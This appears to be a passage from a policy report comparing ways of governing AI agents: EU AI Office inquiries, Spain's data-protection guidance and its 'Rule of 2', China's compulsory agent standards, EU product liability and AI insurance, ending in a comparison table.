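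By November the EU was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

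Those groups campaign for strict rules, but they are right about verification. A request for information is useful only if someone can tell when the answer is wrong. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, and both could report what a questionnaire misses.

Any fine could take years to impose. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, up to a total of ten years. This would stop a company from escaping a fine by stalling, but the model might have been off the market for most of that time.

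### Guidance from data protection authorities

Existing regulators can explain how current law applies to agents without waiting for a new law. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance in February 2026. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that Britain's regulator had already published a similar analysis, and Nannini and colleagues report that the Dutch authority soon followed.

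AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) includes the "Rule of 2", the rule about untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action. Engineers on Google's Chromium browser project wrote the original in 2021 to limit how browsers run risky code, and Meta and others adapted it for agents. A regulator thus adopted a safety rule that companies had written, with no standards committee involved.

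AEPD's version is more flexible than a simple demand for human oversight. An agent may combine any two of the three features, but the organisation has to restrict the remaining one. The refund agent has all three, because it reads strangers' messages, can open customer records and pays out money. The shop could bring it within the rule in several ways:

- An employee approves each refund before the agent pays it.
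- The agent loses access to personal data and sees only an order number and an amount.
- The agent acts only on information whose integrity the shop can guarantee, such as a verified return scan from the warehouse, and never on free text from a customer.

The last two would let the agent keep working overnight. MCP could carry the necessary permissions, but the shop would not learn from the protocol that it needed them.

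AEPD calls the rule a minimum that deals only with cybersecurity. An agent could satisfy it and still refuse refunds because of outdated or biased data. The guide therefore adds measures including separate memory for separate tasks, hard limits on the number of steps an agent takes, ways to reverse its actions, and a second person's approval for important actions. AEPD also warns organisations against blaming the human supervisor for design faults.

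The guidance is not binding, so the authority cannot fine a shop merely for breaking the Rule of 2. It would have to prove a breach of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for which fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. That law binds the organisation that decides how to use personal data and the companies that process the data for it. It gives the authority little power over the people who maintain a protocol, and none over an agent that handles no personal data.

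Enforcement also depends on how much time the authority has. It received 30,931 complaints of all kinds in 2025, 64% more than the year before, according to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims* (2026). Few customers wrongly denied a refund would know enough about the agent's design to complain about it.

### China's compulsory standards

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes their aim as standardising and promoting the use of agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* presents them as the first sign that China treats agents as a distinct subject of regulation, something the AI Act does not do.

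China's guidelines divide agents by sector. Fields such as healthcare and public safety will face compulsory standards, registration with the government and product recalls, while low-risk fields regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Users are to keep the final decision. The guidelines also set a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, so the agencies that restrict agents are also responsible for promoting their rapid adoption.

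In July China's standards administration approved a project for a compulsory national standard on the security of agents that serve the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a report from a Chinese telecoms newspaper, calls it the first of its kind in the world. The standard is meant to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, covering dangers such as leaked information, uncontrolled permissions and misuse of tools. Much of the detail is still missing, because approval only starts the drafting.

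Chinese law forbids companies from selling or providing products and services that do not meet a compulsory standard. A company therefore cannot argue, as it could in Europe, that another method is just as safe. This gives customers more certainty if the standard is good, but a poor or outdated standard could keep a better design off the market.

China can set standards quickly when the subject is narrow. It published a draft compulsory standard on labelling AI-generated content in September 2024 and the final text in March 2025, and the standard took effect in September 2025. Labels are much easier to specify than safe agent behaviour, so the security standard may well take longer.

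Companies still help draft the standards under state control. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that develops AI, leads the work on the security standard with two public institutes. More than 70 companies, universities and institutes helped write a separate series on connecting agents, according to the state news agency report *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (周, 2026). The state chooses the participants and can overrule them, but it depends on industry's knowledge much as the Commission does.

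The series on connecting agents, published in June 2026, has seven parts covering topics such as identity, discovery and tool calls. 祝 (2026) argues in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet industry's needs. But the series' "GB/Z" code marks it as technical guidance, so Chinese companies remain free to use MCP. The Digital Policy Alert's *China* records a further set of security guidelines, issued on 1 July, for organisations that deploy agents.

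### Liability after harm

A liability rule leaves companies to decide how to make an agent safe and makes them pay if they get it wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

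Suppose a personal agent deletes a family's only copies of their photographs while tidying their files. The family can claim for the lost data. If they show that the agent broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court must presume that the agent was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that one is likely.

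A company that meets the safety rules is less protected under liability law than under the presumption of conformity. A court takes the rules into account, but it can still find that the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The company has a defence if the law compelled the defect, but a harmonised standard will rarely provide that defence because the company could have complied in another way. Unlike the presumption of conformity, liability therefore gives companies a reason to fix a danger that a standard has missed.

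The Directive is also stricter about agents that change. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after sale if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update under its control. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If an agent drifted into deleting files, its manufacturer would find it hard to defend the agent by pointing out that it had passed its original assessment.

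Nannini and colleagues describe a failure to meet the Act's accuracy requirements as strong evidence of a defect. For high-risk agents, this will matter mainly from December 2027, because a requirement can hardly count as compulsory before it applies. Agents that are exempt from the high-risk rules because they were already on sale may also be exempt from this presumption of defect, but not from liability.

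The Directive's largest gap is that it doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. The rejected job applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and the shop that paid a false refund would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. The Commission proposed a second directive that would have made some claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

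### Insurance before and after harm

Liability gives companies a reason to buy insurance, and insurers can then set conditions. A company must repeat technical tests every quarter to keep its certificate under AIUC-1, the private standard linked to insurance for agents. Quarterly tests are a better fit for an agent that changes than a single assessment before sale.

In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer policies developed by Armilla, a company that assesses a client's AI before the insurers agree to cover it. A policy can pay out if the AI later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. The insurers therefore have a financial reason to measure drift, unlike most bodies that write rules for agents.

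There is no good evidence yet that such insurance policies make agents safer. The market is small, other insurers prefer to exclude AI, and an insurer cares about losses its client has to pay for. If a wrongly rejected applicant never sues, the insurer has no loss and no reason to demand a better agent.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who writes the rule | Speed | Who checks | What a breach can lead to |
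|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | About six years on average | Usually the provider, then national authorities | Loss of the presumption; a fine if the agent breaches the Act |
| Common specifications | The Commission, unless governments block it | No fixed time; some medical ones were years late | As for harmonised standards | A duty to justify an equivalent solution; a fine if the agent breaches the Act |
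| Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the AI Office | Just over nine months | The AI Office, largely from developers' reports | A fine or withdrawal of the model if it breaches the Act |
| Regulators' guidance | The regulator's staff | Whenever the regulator chooses | The regulator, often after a complaint | A fine if the organisation breaches the underlying law |
| China's compulsory standards | State bodies and the companies they choose | About six months from draft to final text for labelling; unknown for agents | State authorities | A ban on supplying the product |
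| Product liability | Lawmakers and courts | Slow to change, but covers new products at once | A court, after harm | Compensation |
| Insurance | Insurers and their auditors | Usually at each renewal | The insurer or an auditor | Higher cost, or no cover |

Most of the faster methods give fewer people the power to block a rule. The AI Office finished its Code in nine months because no national body could vote it down, and Spain's AEPD needed nobody's consent to publish the Rule of 2. The rules were also faster to produce because they were narrower or softer: the Code covers a small number of model developers, and the AEPD's guidance creates no new duties. The Commission's proposal of October 2026 to speed up standards and NIST's voluntary programme in the United States involve the same trade-off between speed and the number of groups that have a say.

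Precise rules are easier to enforce but need more knowledge to write. For example, a regulator can check whether an agent combines three features. Liability avoids the need for that knowledge in advance because a court judges each case afterwards, but a company then learns what the law expected only after someone has been harmed.

The methods also protect different people. Data protection law covers the shop's refund agent, which falls outside the high-risk standards. Product liability helps the family that lost its photographs but not the applicant who lost a job. App stores, payment networks and other gatekeepers can act faster than any of the authorities in the table, though they do so mainly when their own customers or income are at risk. For the applicant, the AI Act's high-risk rules remain the main source of technical safeguards before the agent makes its decision, whether JTC 21 or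 the Commission writes the details.
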